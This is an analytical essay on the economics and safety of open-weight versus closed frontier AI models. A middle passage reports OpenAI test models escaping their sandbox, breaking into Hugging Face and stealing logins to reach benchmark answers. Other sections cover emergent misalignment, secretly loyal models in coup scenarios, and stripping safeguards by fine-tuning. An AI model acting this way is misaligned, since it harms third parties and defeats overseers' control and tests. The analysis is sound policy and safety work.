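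The chips are also a barrier to using large open-weight models. Kimi K3, like K3.1 Pro, has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up 1.4 terabytes at four bits (half a byte) each. An accelerator, the kind of chip that runs AI models in data centres, often has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone need at least 18 accelerators. According to Interconnected, the actual download is 1.56 terabytes, which needs 20. Some of the difference comes from the storage format, identified in i-SCOOP's *Kimi K3* as MXFP4, which adds an eight-bit scaling number for every 32 weights.

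K3 uses only 104 billion of its weights for any one token, according to NVIDIA. The next token may need different ones, so the operator has to keep all the weights in memory. Servers commonly hold eight accelerators, so an operator would probably use three servers, with 24 accelerators in total. This leaves about 360 gigabytes of memory for the texts the model is working on. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour for each accelerator, the three servers cost about $420,000 a year.

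A bank could easily pay this, but it would be poor value unless the model was busy most of the day. Analysts told Reuters that few customers were likely to run K3 themselves, so most will use a hosting company. This falls short of oligarchical deployment, because nobody can stop a new host from entering the market. But publishing a very large model gives practical control to dozens or hundreds of organizations, and ordinary users have control only through them.

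### Meta and Alibaba

Meta was once the best counterexample to the prediction of closed deployment. It earned its money from advertising. In a July 2024 essay, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that selling access to models was not Meta's business, so publishing Llama did not undercut its revenue as it would a closed developer's. He also resented Apple's control over what Meta could offer on phones and wanted to avoid depending on another company in the same way for AI.

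These reasons still applied in April 2026, yet Meta released Muse Spark without publishing its weights. Two things had changed by then. Llama 4, released in April 2025, was a disappointment, and Cloutier and colleagues blame it for halting the enthusiasm for open models that DeepSeek's R1 had started. Meta then recruited a new research team at enormous expense and spent roughly $70 billion that year on data centres and other capital projects. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open, citing safety.

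Safety may well have played a part, but Meta also had more to lose. A company that has spent this much will want something its rivals lack, and DeepSeek had shown how easily a rival could use Llama when it published its own retrained versions of the model in January 2025. The change suggests that income from another business lets a company afford open release but doesn't guarantee that the company will continue it.

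In August 2026 Meta released a smaller model, Muse Glimmer, with open weights. So Meta still saw some benefit in having outside developers build on its work, and it could get this from a model that would do Meta little harm in competitors' hands. Google similarly releases its small Gemma models with open weights, and OpenAI does the same with gpt-oss. None of the three companies releases its best model this way.

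Alibaba sells cloud computing, so it should gain from open models that encourage people to rent its machines. It has published dozens of Qwen models, which developers around the world use. In 2025, however, it offered its largest models, Qwen2.5-Max and Qwen3-Max, only through its own services. If Alibaba had published them, rival Chinese clouds could have sold access to them too, just as Alibaba's own cloud business was selling cheap subscriptions to other developers' open models.

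Alibaba's motive therefore looks more purely commercial than Meta's. By August 2026, according to Reuters, Alibaba, like Moonshot, was asking large users of a new open model for a share of their revenue. If enough of them agree, Alibaba will have less reason to keep its best models closed.

### The American order of June 2026

On June 12, 2026, three days after releasing Fable 5, Anthropic received a letter from US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required the company to get a Commerce Department licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, with civil and criminal penalties if it did not comply. Anthropic had tested Fable 5's safeguards with the government before releasing it. The government did not publish the letter, according to Just Security, but Bloomberg obtained a copy, and its account appears in News Times' *Lutnick's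 letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

The rule covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). It did not forbid Americans to use the models, but Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company cut off everyone because it had no reliable way to check each customer's nationality.

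Lutnick gave no specific reason for the order, though he cited laws meant to keep technology from the intelligence services of hostile militaries. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the company believed officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic had seen a demonstration in which Fable found a few minor, known software flaws. It argued that other public models could find them too, and that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. It still accepted that government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent legal process.

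The Commerce Department ended the restrictions in two steps. On June 26 Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of organizations (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). On June 30 the department lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Bove (2026) calls the outcome a fragile truce in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. GovConWire lists four commitments Anthropic made to the government, including giving officials access to new models before release.

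For the last four days of June, a government decided by name which organizations could use one of the world's most capable models. This was a literal case of oligarchical deployment. Lutnick could do it with only two letters because the model ran on computers Anthropic controlled. He had no comparable power over Kimi K3, whose weights anyone could download less than four weeks after Fable returned. A government that wants to keep deciding who can use frontier models has a reason to prefer that they stay closed.

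American export law treats open and closed models differently. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, but exempted published weights. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May, before companies had to comply. The exemption followed a general principle that export controls don't apply to technology that is already public. A government that wanted to restrict open-weight models would therefore have to act before publication, and could restrict only companies in its own territory.

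The order is limited evidence of a lasting policy because it lasted only 18 days and rested on doubtful law. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog questions whether letting a foreigner use a hosted model counts as releasing technology, because the Commerce Department has treated cloud computing as a service outside export-control rules. Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026). The order may also have helped open developers, since foreign customers now have a stronger reason to keep an open-weight model as a backup.

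### Whether open developers can pay for the next model

Z.ai's accounts are the best place to check the economic argument, because the company publishes its weights and has had to publish its finances since it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. In the first half of that year its revenue was 954 million yuan (about $142 million), five times as much as a year earlier. After computing and other direct costs it had 252 million yuan left, less than an eighth of the 2,131 million it spent on research and development. It lost 2,072 million yuan overall.

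MiniMax was in a similar position. Its revenue for the same six months was $116.6 million and its adjusted loss more than doubled, according to The Standard's *China's Zhipu AI revenue quintuples in first half, loss narrows*.

Investors have made up the difference. On July 13 Z.ai sold new shares for 27.2 billion yuan, about $4 billion. That would pay for more than six years of research and development at the rate Z.ai spent in the first half of the year, or less than four if spending keeps growing by a third a year, as it has recently. This is comfortable for a company that wants to carry on as it is. But Z.ai's annual research budget of about $630 million is roughly 1% of Anthropic's annualized revenue. To compete on equal terms, Z.ai would have to spend the whole $4 billion very quickly.

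The accounts also contain some evidence that competition from hosts may limit prices and margins less than the invented example suggests. Z.ai roughly doubled its average price for developers between January and the end of August, while their use of its service grew more than fortyfold. The gross margin on its hosted services, the share of revenue left after direct costs, rose from just below zero in the first half of 2025 to 24.6% a year later.

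The shortage of chips is a likely reason that hosts don't compete harder on price. Z.ai complains of a persistent worldwide shortage of computing power, and a host whose machines are full has no reason to cut its prices. Competition could become much harsher once chips are plentiful.

Z.ai's incentives have shifted as it has grown. In the first half of 2025, 85% of its revenue came from installing models on customers' own premises. A year later, 86.5% came from selling access to models it hosts, which is also how Anthropic and OpenAI earn much of their money. Keeping its weights private would now protect more income than it would have when Z.ai mainly sold installations. It already reserves its most sensitive cybersecurity capabilities for vetted researchers and institutions.

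Moonshot has grown faster, though it has not published accounts. Bloomberg's *Moonshot said to eye Hong Kong IPO in early 2027* cites unnamed people who put its annual recurring revenue at $300 million in June and $1 billion by October, with $2 billion expected by December. Moonshot published K3 in the middle of this period, so open weights didn't prevent rapid growth. Sales through its own service and payments from hosts may both have contributed. Hosts would have to sell more than $3.3 billion worth of K3 a year for a 30% share alone to bring Moonshot $1 billion.

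Moonshot also depends on investors' money for now. In June it was seeking its third round of funding in six months, according to Bloomberg's *China’s Moonshot AI Seeks $30 Billion Value in New Funding Talks* (2026). By October investors valued it at about $50 billion, and it was considering raising up to $5 billion more on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Chinese regulators had reportedly opened a data-security investigation into Moonshot and DeepSeek, which could delay the share sale.

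On these figures, companies like Z.ai and Moonshot can probably afford at least one more generation of models, and perhaps several if they keep finding cheaper methods. That should be enough to stay close behind the leaders unless AI progress speeds up sharply. To take the lead, they would need much more money, either from investors or from a sponsor with other income, such as Nvidia or Amazon, that was willing to give away the world's best model. So the economic argument is fairly convincing for the very best systems, but much less so for those a few months behind.

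Moonshot plans to go public in the first quarter of 2027. To do so, it will have to give investors audited accounts, which should show whether hosts are paying for K3.

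## The safety case for open release

In a July 2026 letter on open weights, which Microsoft published, a group of companies says openness may be one of the most important routes to safety. They point out that intruders can breach closed models too, and that outsiders may not notice when a closed model fails. They also think it is risky for a whole society to rely on a handful of closed models.

Many of the people who make this case have money at stake. Axios observes that a company's business model largely predicts its position. Nvidia, for example, launched an Open Secure AI Alliance on July 27 to promote open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities", though it also says the world needs closed models. The arguments should still be judged on their merits, and some of them also come from academics and civil-society researchers with nothing to sell.

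### Research on the weights

Anyone with an account can test how a closed model answers questions, but safety researchers need the weights for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. They also need the weights to test whether an attacker could remove a model's safeguards by retraining it, because testing this properly requires them to retrain the model themselves.

Research on emergent misalignment shows how access to a model's weights helps safety researchers. In early 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write computer code with hidden security flaws. The model then sometimes gave malicious answers on unrelated subjects, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. Betley's group could run this experiment without the weights because OpenAI sells fine-tuning as a service, but without them they couldn't look inside GPT-4o to see what had changed.

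Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues studied the same effect in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned an open-weight Qwen model with 14 billion parameters on bad medical advice, which also made it malicious more generally. They then compared the numbers in its layers when it gave harmful and harmless answers. The average difference was a pattern they could remove while the model was running, which greatly reduced the malicious answers. Removing the same pattern also worked on versions of the model trained on other kinds of bad advice. A developer might therefore be able to watch for one internal warning sign instead of testing for every kind of bad behaviour. OpenAI's researchers found something comparable in GPT-4o the same month, but nobody outside the company could repeat their measurements.

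*Deep Ignorance* (2025), by Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues, tests whether filtering a model's training data can protect it against retraining. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, leaving out text about biology that could help someone make a weapon. They then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on up to 300 million tokens about biological threats. The filtered models resisted this for more than ten times as long as models with earlier kinds of protection, and filtering did not make them worse at unrelated tasks. However, the models could still use dangerous information if a request included it. O'Brien and colleagues published the models so that others could try to break their protection.

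Developers could support much of this research without publishing weights, by letting vetted researchers run experiments on the company's machines. Unlike open release, this would also let outsiders study models that the company never intends to publish. After its models attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI (2026) asked two research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, to assess how the models had behaved. It said they would publish their findings and the terms of their work.

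But under such an arrangement the company decides who gets in and what they see. OpenAI has since deactivated and encrypted one of the models in the July attack, an internal prototype, and restricted its own researchers' access to it. There may be good security reasons for this, but an outsider with a new idea about what went wrong can't test it on the prototype. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski complains that universities can hardly get access to the most advanced systems, although these systems grew out of university research. Konwinski, who doesn't want openness regardless of the consequences, proposes a shared research institution with its own computing power and access to leading models, so that good scientists can work at the frontier without joining a closed company.

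Both studies above used small models. A Qwen model with 14 billion weights fits on a single accelerator, but few university groups could afford many experiments on a model as large as Kimi K3. The research argument is therefore strong for small and medium-sized models and weaker for the most capable ones. It still has some value for the most capable models because some dangerous behaviour may appear only in them; for example, a model with 14 billion weights would probably not have broken into Hugging Face.

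### Defence against attackers

That break-in has become the main example for people who think open models help defenders. OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and the internal prototype on ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can exploit software flaws. It had reduced the models' refusals and switched off the usual filters to measure their full capabilities. The only outside connection was supposed to be a server that supplied software packages. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that server, gained internet access and identified Hugging Face as a possible source of the test answers.

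Fortune (2026) reports that the attack lasted from July 9 to July 13. According to Hugging Face's later timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the models first took over somebody else's code-testing system and used it as a base. They then gave Hugging Face a dataset that ran commands on the server processing it, and went on to collect login details and move through several internal systems. Most of their roughly 17,600 actions failed, but they eventually reached the database with the answers.

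Hugging Face's AI-based monitoring flagged the intrusion, and the company then had to go through more than 17,000 recorded events to find out what the intruder had done. Staff first tried using frontier models through commercial services, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The requests contained real attack commands, and the providers' filters blocked them because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

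Hugging Face's staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, and ran it on their own machines, so the records, which contained stolen passwords, never left the company. The model helped them reconstruct the sequence of events, list the login details the intruder had accessed, and separate real damage from decoys. This took hours instead of the usual days. CAISI (2026), the American government's AI testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released on June 16. Hugging Face was fairly lucky with the timing, since the attack began just over three weeks later.

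The closed models Hugging Face had tried were Claude Opus and Fable, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Hugging Face itself didn't name them. Clem Delangue, its chief executive, said in CBS News' *Transcript* (2026) that his staff had used Nvidia's version of the Chinese model. He saw this as an advantage of open weights, since American companies can modify and run a model wherever it comes from.

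David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, concluded from the incident that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models would do anyway. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models, but advised other organizations to choose and check a model they can run themselves before they need one. A closed model without the filters could presumably have analysed the records too. OpenAI has since admitted Hugging Face to its programme for trusted cybersecurity users, although that access alone would not have kept the stolen passwords in-house.

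Yadav (2026), in *Why OpenAI's Hugging Face Hack is Part of a Wider Problem*, doubts that such programmes can reach the people who need them. Anthropic's programme for its unfiltered Mythos 5 covered about 150 organizations, mainly cybersecurity teams and operators of critical infrastructure, and Hugging Face wasn't one of them. Nobody knows which organization attackers will target next. Yadav, a fellow at the think tank ORF Middle East, is particularly worried about poorer countries, where a hospital in Nairobi or Jakarta would have to defend itself with publicly available tools.

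Delangue told Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, that attackers already use AI agents and ignore any restrictions, so defenders need equal capabilities. He expects a more even balance between the two sides to make everyone safer. This is a good reason to give defenders better access, but publishing the weights gives attackers the same model. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses AI risks, thinks Delangue overstates the benefit. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, he argues that a hospital can't adapt as quickly as a ransomware gang, which can change its tactics in a week.

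A hospital that learns of a flaw in its software has to find every affected machine, wait for the supplier to produce a fix, check that the fix won't disturb medical equipment, and install it without interrupting care. A better AI model speeds up only some of these steps, and a criminal gang needs just one hospital that hasn't finished them. Roye Bass, an analyst at the security company Halcyon, told Axios that criminals can use GLM-5.2 to build tools they used to buy from one another (*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, 2026). Giving both sides the same model could therefore help the gang more than the hospital.

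Small organizations may also struggle to run the model. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* gives its size as 750 billion weights, which take up 375 gigabytes at half a byte each. In the comments under Hugging Face's disclosure, one reader asked whether organizations without expensive servers could respond to such an attack. Another replied that four of Nvidia's small desktop AI machines were enough. That may be true, since four of them together have 512 gigabytes of memory, but a hospital would also need someone who knew how to use them during an emergency.

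In practice most hospitals would hire a security company, and closed developers could vet a few thousand security companies more easily than every hospital in the world. The defence argument is most convincing for organizations like Hugging Face, which have skilled staff and their own computers but may not be on any developer's list of vetted users. It is also most convincing when criminals can already get the model's attacking abilities elsewhere. Papadatos's argument is stronger for a model that would give attackers something new.

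### Dependence on a provider

A business that relies on a closed model can lose access to it at short notice. In June 2025 Windsurf, which makes software for programmers, said that Anthropic had given it less than five days' warning before cutting off nearly all its direct access to several Claude models. OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf at the time. Governments can also interrupt service, as the American order against Fable and Mythos did in June 2026.

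Scientists also need the models they study to remain available. In March 2023, OpenAI gave users three days' notice that it would shut down Codex, its model for writing programs. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton pointed out that about a hundred academic papers had relied on Codex, and that nobody could check their results without it. OpenAI then offered to keep it available to researchers, but their access still depended on the company. With downloaded weights, they could have repeated the experiments for as long as they liked.

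A provider can also change a model without withdrawing it. In April 2025 an update to GPT-4o made it flatter users and praise bad ideas, and OpenAI reversed the update within days. Users could at least notice that change, but Konwinski describes an Anthropic policy that let the company secretly make some answers worse when a user seemed to be using Claude to train a competing model. Anthropic dropped the policy after researchers complained. Konwinski objects less to the policy itself than to Anthropic's assumption that it was entitled to set it.

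Customers of closed services can partly protect themselves against losing access by signing contracts that guarantee a notice period, writing software that works with several models, and keeping an older open-weight model as a backup. A contract won't override a government order, and a company that has fine-tuned a hosted model may not be able to take the result elsewhere. But a backup doesn't have to be the best model available. A bank that loses access to Claude for three weeks can probably manage with an open-weight model from the previous year, so the risk of losing access gives little reason to publish the most capable models.

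A provider that controls access to a model can cut off legitimate users such as banks, but it can also cut off criminals and correct a dangerous fault for everyone at once. People who keep their own copies avoid the provider's bad decisions, but its good decisions don't reach them either. Most users of a large open-weight model still depend on a hosting company, though they can switch to another.

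### Concentration of power

Supporters of open release also worry that the few people who control advanced AI might misuse it. AI Safety Book, the website of a textbook on AI risks, contrasts "bottom-up" misuse by members of the public, which open release makes more likely, with "top-down" misuse by officials and elites, which tight control makes more likely.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers an extreme case in which the United States and its allies merge all their efforts to build AGI. Forethought, a research organization that studies the effects of advanced AI on society, expects the merged project to have more money, chips and talent than any one company would have alone. The project would also have less reason to share its best systems, because it wouldn't face the competition that pushes companies to sell good products quickly and at a reasonable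 price. If it kept those systems for itself, everyone else would fall behind in business, science and politics.

The project would probably also grow close to the government, because the American president can pay much more attention to one project than to five. If the project did something wrong, fewer independent experts would have the knowledge to notice it or a reason to expose it. Forethought thinks this could lead to a coup in the United States or even a permanent dictatorship.

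In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), also published by Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explain how AI could help someone seize a country illegally. Such a takeover has always required soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the state running, and it fails if enough of them refuse. AI systems that did these jobs and obeyed one leader would remove that obstacle. Developers might also train a model to be secretly loyal to someone, and an army could buy and test it without discovering that loyalty. A group with sole access to the best systems could use them to plan the takeover, while its opponents had nothing comparable.

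A company could come to dominate the economy without a coup. If it could do most kinds of office work more cheaply than anyone else, it might take over one industry after another. Open-weight models of similar ability would let other companies compete with it. Konwinski compares AI to railways, electricity and telecommunications, which made their owners powerful because everyone else had to use them. Sacks, quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026), calls the leading closed developers "already a duopoly" in revenue from AI models and accuses them of wanting government to remove their open competitors.

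Open weights would also weaken a would-be dictator's monopoly on capability. A parliament, a newspaper or another country could run a comparable model to investigate what the government was doing. Researchers could look for secret loyalties in published weights, but they can't yet do so reliably, and a plotter would presumably use a private model.

But Forethought's work supports open release only indirectly. It compares one closed project with several closed projects and tentatively favors several, while stressing that this conclusion is very uncertain. It also calls for strong security to stop dangerous models from spreading. To limit the leading project's power, it suggests requiring the leader to sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best. It also suggests requiring the leader to sell rival projects the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power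 (computing power adjusted for improvements in method) used for its best model. If effective computing power grew tenfold each year, selling these weights would limit the leader's advantage to roughly a year. Neither measure involves giving weights to the public.

The strongest objection is that weights are of limited use without computers. A university with 24 accelerators can run one copy of Kimi K3, while a company with 240,000 can run 10,000 copies. If AI systems do most of the world's research and office work, the company will be able to do far more of it than the university, even though both have the weights. Publishing weights does let anyone with enough money enter the market, so it is probably more useful against high prices than against a government that controls the largest data centres.

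Open models also come from only a few suppliers, mostly Chinese, and any of them could close its next model. A country that builds its defences on Kimi or GLM can keep the copy it has, but it relies on Moonshot or Z.ai for a better one. If AI advances very quickly, a leading developer's private model could be far more powerful than a public one that is only a few months older. Open weights would then do little to prevent a takeover when one was most likely.

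### Openness without published weights

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, also fears concentrated power, but he doesn't want developers to publish their weights. In AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, he predicts that the first company to build AGI will hide it for months while using it to develop better systems. The company would keep quiet for fear of a public backlash, government intervention and faster competition. He estimated that the public typically heard of a new capability three to nine months after a company first had it.

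Only a few dozen people would then be checking whether the AI was trustworthy, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which of their warnings to take seriously. Kokotajlo thinks the most likely result is a superhuman AI that doesn't have the goals its developers intended, while the people in charge believe it does. Even if the AI did have the intended goals, the people in charge would have unprecedented power and strong temptations to abuse it.

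He used to think that openness would make things worse by encouraging rivals to race. He now believes they will race about as fast as they can anyway, and that China's government will find out what is going on even if the American public doesn't. He compares this to the Manhattan Project, which stayed secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

Kokotajlo therefore wants openness about what the systems can do and how their developers plan to control them. Once a company's models reached an agreed score on certain tests, it would have to publish the results of its best internal system. It would explain publicly why it believed its work was safe, and its employees could criticize that explanation without asking permission. At least 10,000 outside researchers would get closely monitored access to every model in internal use. He expects this to multiply the brainpower devoted to checking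 for problems by between 10 and 1,000, without giving terrorists the weights. He is more confident about the dangers of secrecy than about these particular rules.

The attack on Hugging Face is a small example of what Kokotajlo has in mind. OpenAI never intended to release the prototype that took part, and the public learned of it because it had broken into another company. Under his rules, outsiders might have known before the attack how good it was at hacking, and thousands of researchers might have been looking for signs that it would ignore limits.

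Of the four arguments for open release, this compromise comes closest to answering the concern about concentration of power. A small group would find it much harder to plan a takeover with an AI if everyone knew its abilities and thousands of outsiders were examining it. But the same executives and officials would still make the decisions, as Kokotajlo admits. One reader, commenting on *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, goes further and argues that real power will lie with whoever chooses the AI's goals, however much the public knows. The compromise also leaves a company free to dominate the economy with a model that only it can sell.

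Kokotajlo's proposal would only partly satisfy the research argument. It would let outside researchers test how the newest models behave, including models that no company would ever publish. But they would have access through a monitored service, which normally returns only answers. Soligo's group could not have done its work that way unless the company also let researchers read and change the numbers inside the model.

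Disclosing a closed model's abilities without releasing the model is a compromise. It would give defenders some warning of new hacking abilities, but it would not give a hospital or a company like Hugging Face a model it could run itself. Users would also still depend on the provider, so a bank could read about a model's abilities and lose access to it the next day.

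## The safety case for closed release

Kokotajlo's compromise leaves the weights with the developer. Supporters of closed release think the weights should stay there, at least for models that could help someone attack a power grid or make a biological weapon. A developer that keeps the weights can correct its mistakes after release, and customers can't remove its safeguards. If the developer also keeps its methods secret, it may have enough of a lead over its rivals to slow down and deal with a safety problem.

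### What a developer can do after release

Suppose a company learns that customers are using its model to break into payroll systems. If the model is closed, the company can search its logs for similar requests, adjust its filters to block them and ban the accounts responsible. It can also retrain the model to refuse such requests and switch every customer to the new version at once. If all this fails, it can take the model offline.

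A company that has published the weights keeps these powers only over its own service. Hosting companies can choose to monitor and ban their own customers. The company can also publish a corrected version, and many honest users will switch to it, but the thieves can go on using the old version on computers they rent or own, where nobody filters or logs their requests. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) writes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that open release of models with dangerous capabilities creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

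*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI releases from 2025. An April update made GPT-4o flatter its users. Outsiders then found that the model also encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the open-weight models it published that August, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

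Published models are also hard to track. People alter them and pass them on, often across borders, so it may be unclear who introduced a fault or who should answer for the harm it causes. The worst misuse so far involves image generators. Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight versions have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. The original developers can't stop this by improving the versions they distribute now.

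Being able to withdraw a model helps less if its developer is slow to notice a problem, and withdrawal doesn't undo harm already done. The permanence of an open release also matters less when the danger fades. A model that can exploit a particular flaw in a web browser is of little use against that flaw once everyone has installed the fix, although a model that can find new flaws stays dangerous for longer. There is no such quick fix for a new biological virus. Irreversibility is therefore a stronger reason to keep a model closed if it has dangerous biological knowledge than if it is good at hacking. In both cases it is a reason to delay open release rather than rule it out, since a company can open a closed model later.

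### Making safeguards last

A developer that wants to publish a model safely has to put the safeguards into the weights. The usual method is to train the model to refuse harmful requests, but fine-tuning can remove this safeguard. Casper and colleagues mention thousands of published text models that people have fine-tuned to disable their safeguards. Fine-tuning for a harmless purpose can also weaken safeguards, so users may make a model less safe by accident.

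When AISI tested the hacking abilities of recent open-weight models, refusals barely hindered the tests. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 might be harder to trick than other Chinese open-weight models, but noted that people who run a model themselves can bypass its safeguards, however robust. With enough data and training, anyone can remove the safeguards from any open-weight model. Casper and colleagues think developers can only hope to make this too much trouble for most people.

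Filtering the training data is more promising, because users can't simply unlock knowledge that a model never acquired. In the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, small models trained without certain biology texts resisted retraining far longer than models with earlier protections. Casper and colleagues, several of whom worked on that project, find the wider evidence mixed. Filtering seems to work best for a whole area of science or engineering, and less well for a narrow scientific topic or for general habits such as politeness and refusing harmful requests.

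One attempt to use filtering on gpt-oss had little effect. It is hard to tell why some attempts succeed and others fail, because developers often don't publish how much text they removed or how much computing power they used to remove it.

Hacking is an especially difficult case because finding and fixing a flaw takes much the same knowledge as finding and exploiting one. Removing that knowledge could make a model worse at ordinary programming. Leaving cybersecurity data out of the training of Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro lowered its score on a hard security test by only about ten points.

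Filtering also has practical problems. The *Deep Ignorance* filter used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training, but it also threw out many harmless documents. A filter that works in English may miss the same instructions in another language. The developer may not discover that the filter has failed until the end of a long training run, and then has to start again. Larger models may need stricter filters because they learn more from fewer examples, and they might work out some of the missing knowledge from harmless text. Filtering may already be worthwhile for biology, but nobody has shown that it would make a frontier model safe to publish.

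Closed models' safeguards fail too. In several of the experiments that Casper and colleagues cite, researchers used closed developers' fine-tuning services to undo a model's safeguards without access to the weights. Users also find jailbreaks, and in June the American government apparently believed that somebody had found one for Fable. However, a closed developer can block a jailbreak once it learns of it, and can stop selling fine-tuning.

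### Keeping enough of a lead

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2016), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that openness could leave a careful developer too little time for safety work. By openness he mainly meant publishing source code, algorithms and scientific ideas as soon as practicable. At the time, most leading companies still published much of their research.

Bostrom considered two problems that extremely advanced AI would raise: how to build an AI that does what its designers intend (the control problem), and how to ensure that the people or institutions that gain power from it use it for the common good (the political problem). He expected openness to make the control problem harder by narrowing the gaps between competitors.

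If everyone has the same algorithms and code, developers will differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them will be close to the front. Suppose the leader has a working AI but needs another six months to design, install and test its controls, perhaps because they depend on details of the finished system. With a one-year lead, it can do this work and still be first, but with a four-month lead it must either skip some of the work or let a rival that may be less careful overtake it.

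Controls might also make the AI less useful. Bostrom imagined a safe AI that ran a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. A leader could use it and stay ahead only if the lead was large, and perhaps only until somebody found a better method. With many competitors close behind, at least one would probably go ahead without adequate controls. A large group would also find it harder to agree that nobody should do so.

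Openness can especially help small teams when progress depends on ideas. Bostrom's paper includes a simple model, which he calls unrealistic, where building the AI takes several key ideas and researchers find each one independently. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a small team has a 10% chance of finding each idea within some period and a large company has a 50% chance. If the AI takes four ideas and nobody shares any, the company is 5⁴, or 625, times as likely as the team to find them all. If three are already public, the company is only five times as likely to find the fourth.

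Bostrom accepted that openness would make it less likely that a small group could keep the benefits of AI for itself. But he thought cooperation would be harder in a world with many independent holders of advanced AI. If some future technology made attack much easier than defence, one of those holders would probably use it eventually. He also did not expect the AIs to keep each other in check reliably, because developers who shared their code might build AIs that all had the same fault.

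He treated safety methods differently, writing that openness about them "seems unambiguously good" as long as it doesn't reveal too much else. If the leader publishes a method that cuts the time needed to test an AI's controls from six months to two, every developer can be more careful with less delay, and none of them gets closer to building a more powerful system.

Openness about capabilities helps governments and the public prepare, but it might also make competitors race harder. Kokotajlo worries less about this because he thinks competitors are already moving about as fast as they can.

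Bostrom called his conclusions tentative and also gave reasons to favour openness. Outsiders may improve safety more than capability, because a developer can more easily fool itself about its AI's safety than about how well the AI works. Rivals who expect to share the benefits whoever wins have less reason to cut corners. Early openness also does less harm, since ideas published years before advanced AI arrives would probably have spread by then anyway. But a developer that plans to become secretive later can't credibly promise to share what it eventually builds.

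Bostrom's argument is hard to apply today mainly because the leading closed developers are so close to one another. On the Artificial Analysis index in late October 2026, Anthropic's best model was one point ahead of OpenAI's. If Anthropic paused for six months, OpenAI and Google could overtake it even if every open-weight developer disappeared. Secrecy can give the closed companies a lead over the followers, but they would still need to agree among themselves before any of them could safely use it. A company with a comfortable lead might also use it to make money.

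Published weights also reveal less than the code and ideas Bostrom had in mind. A rival that downloads a finished model can study it and distil from it, but doesn't get the training data or methods. His argument is therefore a better reason to keep methods secret than weights.

### Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it called the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish by itself. An exploit is a program or technique that uses a software flaw to attack a system. Anthropic gave the model only to selected defenders because it expected other developers' models to have the same ability soon.

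On September 29, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic, who had tested Z.ai's latest model, announced in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that this had happened. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai had specifically trained GLM-5.3 to find software flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. Baptista and Chen reported that when Z.ai introduced the model in August, it delayed publishing the weights for about two weeks to finish security checks.

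Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, a test that uses flaws in part of the Chrome browser, and Mythos Preview did so in 56. Kumari also reports that GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4% of a sample of 100 tasks from one of Anthropic's own tests. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* reports 6% for Mythos and zero for both Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The difference between GLM-5.3 and Mythos, two tasks in 100, is too small to mean much.

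GLM-5.3 also found previously unknown browser flaws and combined them into a working exploit over the course of a day, with less than an hour of a researcher's attention. Anthropic reported the flaws to the software's maintainers. A smaller version of the model, GLM-5.3-Flash, combined two known flaws into an exploit in eight hours for $20.40.

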